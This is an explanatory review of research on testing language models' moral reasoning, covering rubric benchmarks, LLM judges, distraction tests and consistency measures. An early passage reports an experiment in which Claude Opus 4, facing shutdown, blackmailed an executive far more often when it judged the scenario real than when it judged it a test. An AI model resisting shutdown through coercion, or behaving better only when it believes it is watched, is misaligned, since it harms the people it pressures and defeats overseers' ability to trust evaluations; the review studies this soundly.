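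Researchers can also look inside the model by training a probe, a small program that predicts a property, such as whether a prompt uses utilitarian language, from the model's internal activity. But *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe finds, and that such probes partly respond to the wording of benchmark questions.

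Researchers can also intervene by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. A "utilitarian" vector may make the answers more utilitarian without capturing utilitarian reasoning. To test for this, the 2026 paper compares each vector with the matching vector for a rival framework. If a "duty" vector raises the utilitarian score just as much, the effect isn't specific to utilitarianism. The paper's title states its conclusion about the vectors it tested. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* likewise concludes that current methods for studying models' internals can't confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

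### Answering differently in a test

A test of competence also assumes that the model would respond the same way outside the test. People often don't. A nurse, for example, may answer more scrupulously when she knows that someone is checking her honesty. Models can often recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both evaluations and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

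A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model behaves differently when it does so, and a 2025 Anthropic experiment suggests that this can happen. Claude Opus 4 controlled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

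The comparison suggests a causal link but doesn't establish one, because the researchers didn't assign the two beliefs at random. Something else, such as how closely the model had read the emails, might have influenced both what it concluded and what it did. Later in 2025, Anthropic addressed this by suppressing the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This is better evidence of a causal link, though an intervention can affect more than the concept it targets.

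An ethics question about a runaway trolley is easier to recognise as a test than a long medication record with one wrong entry, so the unfiltered material that Snoswell and colleagues recommend for testing moral sensitivity could also make tests harder to recognise. A hospital could also compare the chatbot's test answers with its advice to real nurses, if the nurses consented and someone removed the patients' details.

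## Can the steps of moral reasoning be scored?

A chatbot that gives the nurse poor advice may have overlooked a fact, given one too little weight or drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow. A single grade for the whole answer doesn't distinguish these faults, so some researchers divide moral reasoning into steps and score each one. They can then grade an answer without first deciding whether the nurse should report her colleague.

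Kilov and colleagues asked language models and people to carry out five steps. In the nurse's case, these could be:

- noticing the morally relevant features, such as that the colleague has told nobody
- saying why each feature matters, for example because a hidden error can happen again
- deciding how much each feature matters compared with the others
- combining the reasons into a verdict
- asking for missing information, such as whether the hospital punishes staff who make mistakes

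The later steps depend on the earlier ones. A chatbot that never notices the colleague's silence can't explain why it matters, so a low grade for its reasons may only reflect its failure to notice. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that this affected their comparisons, and recommend giving every reasoner the same material at each step. For example, a tester could give ten chatbots the same list of features and ask them only to weigh those features. Their grades for weighing would then be comparable, but wouldn't show whether they could have noticed the features themselves.

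### Comparing answers in pairs

In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues drew 12 short cases from four published collections. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions about all five steps. So did 22 members of the public, who took three cases each. For each case, the researchers kept the first answer from each model and what they considered the best human answer. They then showed pairs of answers to 590 raters, who chose the better one at each step.

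To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model. If *p* is the probability that raters prefer an answer from source *i* to one from source *j*, then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ.

This has the same form as Rasch's model for questionnaires. The researchers set the public's *β* at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for noticing relevant features, so raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than the public at noticing, and no model did significantly worse at any step.

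For the second experiment, the researchers wanted the relevant features to be harder to notice, so they took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and add irrelevant details. An expert in moral philosophy then picked the best 12. This time professional philosophers answered too, and 586 new raters compared the pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for noticing fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time, down from 53%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than the public at noticing, while the other three models did about as well as the public. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a verdict, and Gemini did better than the public at identifying missing information.

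Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy cases can make models look better at moral reasoning than they are. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than the amount of irrelevant detail. They also used different stories, human answers and raters, most of whom lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. A cleaner test would compare answers to tidy and cluttered versions of the same stories. The human baseline also rests on 12 hand-picked answers in each experiment, whereas nobody picked out the models' best answers. All six models are now old, and all the cases concerned dealings between individuals.

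The philosophers' answers scored no higher than the public's at any step. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday cases. But the raters were lay people, who may have given no credit for subtle points when they didn't see why those points mattered.

The raters' agreement was also weaker than it looks. On average, 72% of them chose the more popular answer in the first experiment and 73% in the second. The researchers planned eight ratings for each comparison. If eight people chose at random, the more popular answer would still get about 64% of the choices on average, because eight random choices usually don't split evenly.

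### Scoring answers against a rubric

Comparing pairs of answers shows only which ones raters prefer. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer separately, using a rubric, or list of weighted criteria. In some of its 1,000 cases, a person wants advice, such as on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system, such as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules, has to act by itself.

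The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per case. A second expert reviewed each rubric. Each criterion has a weight from +3 ("critically important") to −3 ("critically detrimental"). About 39% of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations, and 24% concern "logical process", or explaining how the considerations interact. The rest concern whether the reasoning is clear and whether the outcome is helpful and avoids harm.

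An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 in the opposite case. The following rule satisfies those conditions:

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight,

where the minus signs on negative weights are ignored. By this rule an answer earns points for what it leaves out. Negative criteria carry about 10% of the total weight in the benchmark, so a blank page would score about 10.

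Chiu and colleagues graded the written reasoning of 14 models on 500 of the cases, though for most of the commercial models they had only summaries of it. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm, but only 53% of those on identifying considerations and 48% of those on logical process. These averages come from the paper's table of results; its text gives lower ones, including 41.5% for logical process. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning left out the risk that students who rely on a tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament.

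The models' moral reasoning scores barely correlated with their results on math and coding tests. The paper concludes from this that such tests can't predict moral reasoning. But with so few models, the measured correlation could be near zero even if the true correlation is moderate.

In a smaller set of 150 cases, models must reason within one named moral theory. The models averaged 66% on Kantian ethics and 65% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 57% on the contractarianism of David Gauthier, who derived morality from agreements between self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two theories may be more common in academic writing. Kierans and colleagues object that without a shared account of how to apply each theory, nobody can tell whether a model misunderstood a principle or misapplied it.

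### A rubric for the nurse's case

Suppose a hospital writes a four-criterion rubric to grade two answers. Answer A reads: "Future patients could be at risk. This patient has a right to know. The colleague could face punishment. The nurse should report the error." Answer B reads: "The nurse should report the error, because the same mix-up could kill the next patient. That matters more than the colleague's embarrassment, which she can reduce by speaking to her first."

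| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the risk to future patients | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions the patient's right to know | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions the effect on the colleague | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains how the considerations support the advice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Answer A scores 80% and answer B scores 70%, although A never uses the considerations it lists. Changing A's last sentence to "The nurse should stay silent" would leave its score at 80%, but the same change to B would contradict B's reasons.

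Even if the hospital raised the weight of the last criterion to 3, the highest that *MoReBench* allows, the two answers would tie at 8 points out of 11. B ignores the patient's right to know, which is a real fault and might be used to defend A's score, but A earns three points for a sentence that plays no part in its advice.

Kierans and colleagues object that a model may earn credit on MoReBench for listing considerations without integrating them, or lose credit for reasoning that it leaves implicit. Chiu and colleagues can reply that their criteria on logical process test for integration, and that the models did worst on those. That is fair, but many more criteria concern identifying considerations, so a model can make up for poor integration with a long list.

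A stricter rule would give points for a consideration only if the answer explains how it affects the advice. Answer A would then score 0 and answer B would keep its 7 points. This would still score only the stated reasons, so the hospital would also have to vary the case to find out whether those reasons influenced the advice.

The choice of which answers earn points matters more once developers train models on the scores. If a list earns more points than an argument, the trained models will tend to write lists. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* already compares ways of training models on MoReBench scores.

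### Length and style

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families in *MoReBench*, a smaller model outscored the largest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models write out more of their reasoning, while large ones can do more of it without writing it down.

The benchmark therefore has a second version, MoReBench-Hard, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters. If one model averages 60 points with 4,000 characters and another averages 20 points with 500, their corrected scores are 15 and 40, so the order reverses. This correction makes sense only if an answer twice as long should score twice as high, and nobody has shown that good moral reasoning works that way. Kierans and colleagues object that it encourages minimal answers that meet the criteria without showing the reasoning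 behind them. A simpler solution would be to give every model the same word limit.

A word limit wouldn't remove differences of style. In the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, raters could have preferred an answer for its polish at every step. The researchers suggest having a language model rewrite the human answers, or people rewrite the models' answers, so that they all sound alike. But a rewriter may also repair a weak argument, so somebody would have to check that the reasons stayed the same.

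### What does a score of 60% or 70% mean?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar tested newer models on MoReBench. Open-ended answers from 13 models scored between 63 and 75 on the original rubrics. Zhu and Lazar point out that unless people do the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is worse than, about as good as, or better than human reasoning.

Chiu and colleagues checked their rubrics against reasoning written by experts, which gives the nearest thing to a human score. Experts wrote reasoning of low, medium and high quality for 30 cases, at about 500 words each, and other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two high-quality sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the rubrics are not biased towards one verdict. It also suggests that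 experts who reason well may still meet only about half of another expert's criteria. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the online forum LessWrong, the rubrics separate bad reasoning from good but distinguish poorly between medium and high quality.

This doesn't show that the newer models reason better than the experts. The experts wrote to a set length and covered only 30 cases, while the models had no length limit and covered hundreds. A fair comparison would give both the same cases and the same word limit.

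Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write a rubric for each case, as the experts had done. They then measured how much of the experts' rubrics the models' rubrics captured across 100 cases.

| Model | Share captured by its rubric (%) | Score of its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
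| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The results support the paper's claim that models know about considerations they leave out of their answers. Someone advising the nurse in a few paragraphs has to be selective, and omitting a minor point can be good judgement. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models recognise as many moral considerations as large ones, or the task is too easy to tell them apart. Researchers could investigate this by scoring a list that a model wrote for one case against the rubric for another. If the list still captures a large share of the rubric, much of what the models captured is generic advice such as "consider everyone affected".

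Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts' did. Most of the extra points were about how to conduct the analysis, such as separating facts from assumptions. The experts and the models contributed about the same number of unique points on consequences, harms and benefits.

The paper's other explanation for the low scores is that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of them as breaking the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. After the researchers had models rewrite those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9.

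Some of the original criteria were clearly too demanding, because they combined several requirements or insisted on particular words. But others required an answer to name a consideration and explain how it affects the reasoning. In the nurse's case, such a criterion might be "explains why the risk to patients outweighs the colleague's distress". If someone rewrites it as "considers the risk to patients", answer A passes. The higher scores could therefore mean that the old criteria were unfair, or that the new ones test less. Zhu and Lazar concede that current rubrics can't check whether a recommendation is consistent with the weighing behind it.

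### Language models as judges

MoReBench uses a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to judge whether hundreds of answers meet thousands of criteria. Running it on the test sample cost $1.91, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5, which was only slightly more accurate.

A model can't reliably judge whether an answer has noticed what matters morally unless it can notice this itself, and that is the ability researchers want to test. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* calls this a bootstrapping problem and compares it to students marking each other's homework.

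Rubrics reduce the problem because the experts have already decided what matters. A judge doesn't need to know why future patients are important to check whether an answer mentions them. But it does need some moral understanding to check whether the answer explains why future patients matter *more* than the colleague. The judge is therefore least trustworthy on the criteria that separate answer B from answer A.

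Chiu and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with those of human experts on 7,176 answer-criterion pairs. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.75). The judge's F1 score was about 76 out of 100. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for met criteria and a matching one for unmet criteria. The score for met criteria combines the share of them that the judge marked as met with the share of its "met" marks that were correct.

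Errors of this size can change what a score means. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the criteria that an answer meets and wrongly accepts 25% of those it doesn't meet. If answers meet 60% of their criteria, these error rates give an F1 of about 77. Let *t* be the true share of criteria that an answer meets. Ignoring the weights, its expected score is

0.8*t* + 0.25(1 − *t*) = 0.25 + 0.55*t*.

An answer that meets 80% of the criteria then scores 69%, and one that meets 50% scores about 53%. The judge's mistakes shrink a gap of 30 points to about 16. These error rates are invented. Scores near 90 on the rewritten criteria suggest that the real judge misses fewer points when the criteria are simple, or accepts them too readily. Still, the judge's mistakes may account for part of the gap between 70 and 100.

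Zhu and Lazar relied on the same judge, and used GPT-5.4 to match, criticise and rewrite criteria while also testing it. They had a second model review the rewrites, but both models may miss the same errors. Human raters are imperfect too, since a researcher who pays people online for their moral judgements may receive a model's. The 2026 study of moral sensitivity cites research in which language models helped to write up to 45% of the responses to a survey.

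### Noticing under distraction

As Snoswell and colleagues complained, whoever writes a packaged case has already done much of the noticing. In an appendix, Kilov and colleagues add that the wording gives hints too. The writers of these cases use loaded words such as "steal" or "lie" and end with a choice, and readers assume that every detail is relevant.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, which Kilov also led, offers a test that needs no judge. If a detail is morally irrelevant, adding it shouldn't change which features a model identifies as morally relevant. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write cases and selected 1,000, covering concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty in settings from personal relationships to public institutions. They added five kinds of distraction: an unrelated negative, neutral or positive story, irrelevant details within the case, or an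 earlier conversation about something else. Eight models listed each case's morally relevant features with and without each distraction.

The researchers compared the lists using a program that represents each text as a series of numbers, and measured how close two texts were by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. They matched each feature on one list to the closest feature on the other and averaged the similarities. Lists from unrelated cases gave a baseline between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. With distractions, every model averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, well above its baseline. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect unstable lists.

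This result seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that models notice less in cluttered cases. The models tested in 2026 were newer, but the cases also differed. The researchers removed morally loaded language in 2025, whereas in 2026 they preferred cases that scored high on a dictionary of moral words, because they wanted clear examples. If a model still finds features marked by words like "betrayed" in a cluttered case, it can ignore distractions, but it may not be able to find the one wrong dose in a long medication record.

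The average can also hide the loss of an important feature. Suppose a model lists three features of the nurse's case: the colleague's silence, the possible punishment and the risk to future patients. After a distraction, it leaves out the risk to future patients. If the closest matches for the three original features score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.80, far above the floor. Distractions changed how many features most models listed. The authors think this mainly reflects how finely the models divided the same content, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral change.

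Nobody has to grade the lists, so the test avoids the bootstrapping problem and style can't sway a rater. But someone still has to decide which details are irrelevant. In this study, GPT-5.4 wrote the added details, and two experts who checked a sample of 30 cases agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

Stability also doesn't show that a list is correct. The floors offer some protection against generic lists, because a model that gave the same list for every case would have a floor close to 1. But a model that always listed the drug's name and the ward's number would be stable and specific to the case, and still miss what matters. The paper's evidence that models identify the right features comes from earlier comparisons with people.

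The test also doesn't cover what a model does with the features. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The stability test used stories from that study, and the lists of features hardly changed. A model might therefore list the same features after a sad story and still change its advice to the nurse, so testers need to record the verdict along with the list.

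## Can consistency be measured in place of correctness?

Suppose a chatbot advises the nurse to report her colleague's error, then reads an irrelevant sad story and advises her to stay silent. If only one of these answers is right, a tester can tell that the chatbot made a mistake without knowing which answer is right. Consistency therefore appeals to people who want to test moral reasoning without an answer key.

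An agent's consistency sets an upper limit on its accuracy but doesn't guarantee any. If a chatbot answers the same question 100 times, saying "report" 90 times and "stay silent" 10 times, and exactly one of the two is correct, then it is right either 90% or 10% of the time. A chatbot that gives the same answer every time is right either always or never. If both options are permissible, a chatbot can change its answer without making a mistake.

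### Three kinds of consistency

Lazar separates three properties that people often run together:

- **Repeatability:** the agent gives the same answer to the same question. (Lazar's own word for this is "consistency".)
- **Robustness:** the agent gives the same answer when only morally irrelevant details change.
- **Coherence:** the agent's judgements about different cases fit together.

A chatbot that always recommends whichever option the question mentions first is repeatable but not robust. One that always tells nurses to report errors and doctors to hide them may be both, but its judgements don't fit together unless some relevant difference between nurses and doctors explains them.

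Even repeatability depends on what counts as the agent's answer. If a chatbot says "report" 70% of the time, two separate answers will differ 42% of the time. But if it answers 25 times and gives the majority verdict, it will say "report" about 98% of the time. Lazar asks whether the variation makes such a model incompetent or whether the result of many samples is its true answer. For practical purposes, a hospital should test the chatbot the way nurses will use it, and most nurses will ask only once.

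### Choices that don't form a ranking

Coherence is harder to test, because an agent should often give different answers about different cases. Many researchers start with transitivity. Someone who thinks that hiding an error from a patient is worse than betraying a colleague's confidence, and that betraying the confidence is worse than breaking a hospital rule, should think that hiding the error is worse than breaking the rule.

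Since people and language models don't always choose the same way, researchers use a version of this condition that allows for variation. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that an agent picks *a* over *b* as the worse wrong. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if *P*(*a*, *b*) ≥ ½ and *P*(*b*, *c*) ≥ ½, then *P*(*a*, *c*) ≥ ½.

An agent violates this if it picks *a* over *b* 70% of the time and *b* over *c* 60% of the time, but *a* over *c* only 40% of the time. It usually picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, so no three numbers for wrongness can represent its usual choices.

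However, orderly rankings can produce the same percentages. Suppose a ten-member ethics committee makes each choice by asking one member at random. Four members rank the wrongs *a*, *b*, *c* from worst to least bad, three rank them *c*, *a*, *b*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Seven members then put *a* above *b*, six put *b* above *c*, and four put *a* above *c*. The Marquis de Condorcet described voting cycles like this in the eighteenth century. A language model trained on many people's writing might similarly draw on several rankings.

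The condition is also easy to meet without having any preferences. An agent that flips a fair coin for every pair satisfies it, because every probability is exactly ½.

### Do language models rank moral values?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongs and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six groups of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and presented all 21 pairings of the principles in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all.

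They read off the probability that a model would answer "1" or "2", so they didn't need to repeat any question, but they had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They then ran three tests on each set.

| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking that the model follows at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 |
| Strict | One ranking that the model follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
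| Mixture | Choices that could come from drawing at random among several rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 passed the weak test, weak stochastic transitivity, on 10 of its 12 sets. It also accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the strict test. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak test on nine sets but never passed the strict one.

Passing 36 of 60 is well above chance. A model that leaned one way or the other at random on each of the 21 pairs would pass the weak test about once in 416 attempts, because only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible patterns form a ranking.

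But the rankings may not reflect moral judgements. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two descriptions, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's rankings, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad, and most of the other wrongs also changed places. A bias towards one position could cause this. If the pairs followed a fixed list of principles, a model that always chose the first description would produce a perfectly consistent ranking that matched the list, and reversing the pairs would reverse the ranking. However, the count of 26 uses a strict standard, since even swapping two nearly tied principles counts as a change.

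The researchers then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do. Four of the five models now passed both the weak and the mixture tests, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had not passed the mixture test on any single set. The invented figures below show how an average can produce a ranking that neither of its parts has.

| Order of presentation | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *a* over *c* | Ranking |
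|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 40% | None |
| Reversed | 40% | 40% | 90% | None |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 65% | *a*, *b*, *c* |

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact. A defender of averaging can reply that scientists average repeated readings to remove error, and that averaging over both orders should likewise remove a bias towards the first option. But an average estimates something about the model only if the model has an underlying policy that the wording of a question distorts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* leaves open whether there is such a policy or whether the model's reactions to wording are all there is. Researchers could look for an underlying policy by checking whether the average ranking from three groups of descriptions predicts the model's choices in the other three.

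The agreement between the four models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Human raters had judged the descriptions of physical harm more severe than those of disloyalty in all six groups, so the models may have responded to the severity of the examples rather than to the principles.

### The claim that values emerge

A more optimistic view of models' coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They averaged over both orders of presentation, then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*) that fitted the choices as well as possible. On their model,

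*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the AI system will choose the better one Φ(1) = 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in more capable models. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. They concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these emerge as models grow.

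Mazeika and colleagues also noticed the effects of presentation order. When a model always answers "A" whichever outcome is listed there, they interpret this as expressing indifference in a forced choice. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then predict the model's other choices better. The improvement doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or biased towards "A", but 50% is accurate in either case because the content of the options made no difference to the answer.

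### Seven steps up a ladder

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices doesn't show whether it extends to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Each statement and its variants formed a seven-step "ladder" from least to most worth choosing. A ladder about a painkiller, for example, might run from barely helping to removing all pain.

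They checked the ladders with another model, GPT-5.5, and kept 100 of the 146. They then compared every step with 30 other statements, making each comparison 20 times. If a model prefers the original painkiller to some other benefit, it should prefer a stronger painkiller to that benefit at least as often.

Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model produces 3,000 curves. The paper defines the score as the percentage of curves that pass, meaning that the win rate never falls from one step to the next, so a higher score means more coherence. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% pass, but the curve would fail if the fifth were 45%. In his essay, Lazar describes the score the other way round, as the proportion of cases that violated the expected order.

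The 16 model configurations scored 59.5% on average. The lowest score was 10.1%, from a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant. The table shows the scores of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
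| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. They also conclude that reasoning helps. It improved the scores of five of the six models but lowered GLM-4.5's by almost nine points.

When models in the study compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the researchers' order 97.3% of the time, which is good evidence that the ladders were not confusing. A model that fails on a curve is therefore usually contradicting its own judgements as well as the researchers'.

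But the passing standard is strict, because one different answer out of 20 can create a dip. Most curves rose overall, and 77.2% had a statistically reliable trend. For the base model, the figure was 87.4%. That model's curves were based on the probabilities it gave to each answer, which may show tiny dips that 20 separate answers would miss.

The test is also lenient in that flat curves pass. A model that always chooses the painkiller at all seven steps never dips, but its choices give no evidence that it takes into account how well the painkiller works. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score and the smallest share of curves with a reliable trend, 58.0%. Flat curves can be sensible, because even a weak painkiller may be better than a coffee mug, but a separate score for curves that aren't flat would help.

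The two studies' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. If each of the six steps up a ladder has an independent 8% chance of a dip, then 0.92⁶, or about 61%, of the curves will pass. A model can therefore be coherent in the large majority of single comparisons and still fail many tests that require seven results to be in order. Neither study is mainly about morality. Of the 100 ladders, 29 concern American politics and 15 concern personal finances.

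### Consistency as a precondition

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* presents consistency as something a system needs before it can follow any moral standard. The paper sets four conditions:

- **Verdict stability:** rewording a situation doesn't change the verdict.
- **Monotonicity:** as one morally relevant quantity increases, such as the amount of harm, the verdict stays the same or moves in one direction.
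- **Decisiveness:** the system nearly always gives the same verdict on the same situation.
- **Pareto viability:** if everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the system chooses that option.

Only the condition of Pareto viability involves a moral commitment. The paper uses it because the known proofs that no method can fairly combine conflicting preferences don't apply when everyone agrees. The paper acknowledges that people could dispute its judgements about when everyone agrees and who has legitimate authority.

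Suppose a chatbot recommends reporting in 10, 30, 60, 40 and 90% of its answers as the nurse's colleague makes increasingly dangerous errors. The rate moves by 20 + 30 + 20 + 50 = 120 points in total but ends 80 points higher than it started. Monotonicity is the net change divided by the total movement, which is 80/120, or 0.67, before a correction for chance. Decisiveness is 1 minus the average of 4*p*(1 − *p*) across the levels of danger, where *p* is the rate at each level. A chatbot that recommends reporting 50% of the time at every level scores 0, and one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.64. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of all four scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

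Nine models were each put in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, the model is told to wait for legal review while a chemical leak gets worse. In another, a confused elderly customer might be sold an upgrade. In the third, a customer asks a financial company what it does with her data, and the model is supposed to send her a link instead of answering. Each task came in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness.

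No model met all the conditions in all three tasks. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the question about data. At one level of seriousness, rewording alone caused a 99-percentage-point change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action. Three tasks are too few to rank the models, but a single change that large shows that a model isn't robust in that task.

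Decisiveness is the most debatable condition. On a dilemma that divides people evenly, a model that accepts the act half the time would match the spread of human judgements, which is what Russo and colleagues wanted, but its decisiveness would be 0. Which score matters depends on the model's use. Someone who wants to know what the public thinks needs the spread, but two nurses who bring the same problem to a chatbot could reasonably complain if it told only one of them, at random, to stay silent.

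### Would a cruel agent pass?

An agent could get a perfect score on the elderly customer's case by recommending the upgrade whenever her side and the company disagree, even when it costs half her monthly pension. As long as it did what both sides wanted when they agreed, its verdicts would be stable, monotonic and decisive.

The transitivity tests are even less sensitive to moral content. A model that reversed all its judgements, always calling the lesser wrong the worse one, would get the same results on all three. The ladders would detect this reversal, but only because someone has already decided which end of each ladder is better.

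Coherent choices can also reveal objectionable values. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to GPT-4o's choices and calculated from it that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They could calculate this rate only because the choices were consistent enough for a utility function to fit them.

Defenders of these tests accept the point. Wasson and colleagues call transitivity necessary but not sufficient for moral competence as they define it. Ajayi and colleagues say that trust requires values that are socially acceptable as well as coherent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes its conditions as a floor, not a target. On the question about data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the information and Kimi K2.6 usually followed the company's instruction not to, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. The paper presents this neutrality as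 an advantage, which it is for a test of reliability, but someone else must then judge which policy is better.

Lazar also argues that coherence matters because AI systems will meet situations that no test included, and if a system's judgements don't fit together, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to what it will do there. This is a strong argument for measuring coherence alongside the content of a system's values, but not for measuring it alone, since coherence would make a cruel system more reliably cruel.

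Using the scores in training is riskier than using them in a test. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their method could provide a reward signal for making models more coherent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* warns against using its own score this way for now, because a model could raise the score by following rigid rules. The ladders have a similar problem, since a model can avoid dips by ignoring the differences between the steps.

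### Would a thoughtful agent fail?

If consistency is a minimum standard, every competent agent must meet it, and there are reasons to doubt this. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in banking and design, and neither is better. She might choose design over banking with a bonus, and later give up design for banking without the bonus. Her choices form a cycle, since she prefers banking with the bonus to banking without it, but Chang defends her freedom to choose this way.

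*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tries to avoid this problem by changing only one quantity at a time, along a scale whose order nobody disputes. For example, everyone agrees that a larger chemical leak is worse than a smaller one. This helps, but the agent still has to weigh the leak against its instructions, and there may be a middle range where neither outweighs the other and a thoughtful agent might go either way.

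A better reply is that an agent can have a settled policy for such cases. The paper counts a model as decisive if it consistently waits for a human to decide. An adviser to thousands of nurses has good reason to adopt such a policy, since fairness requires treating similar cases alike. The reply is less convincing for a person choosing a career, who has no obligation to anyone to make the same choice again.

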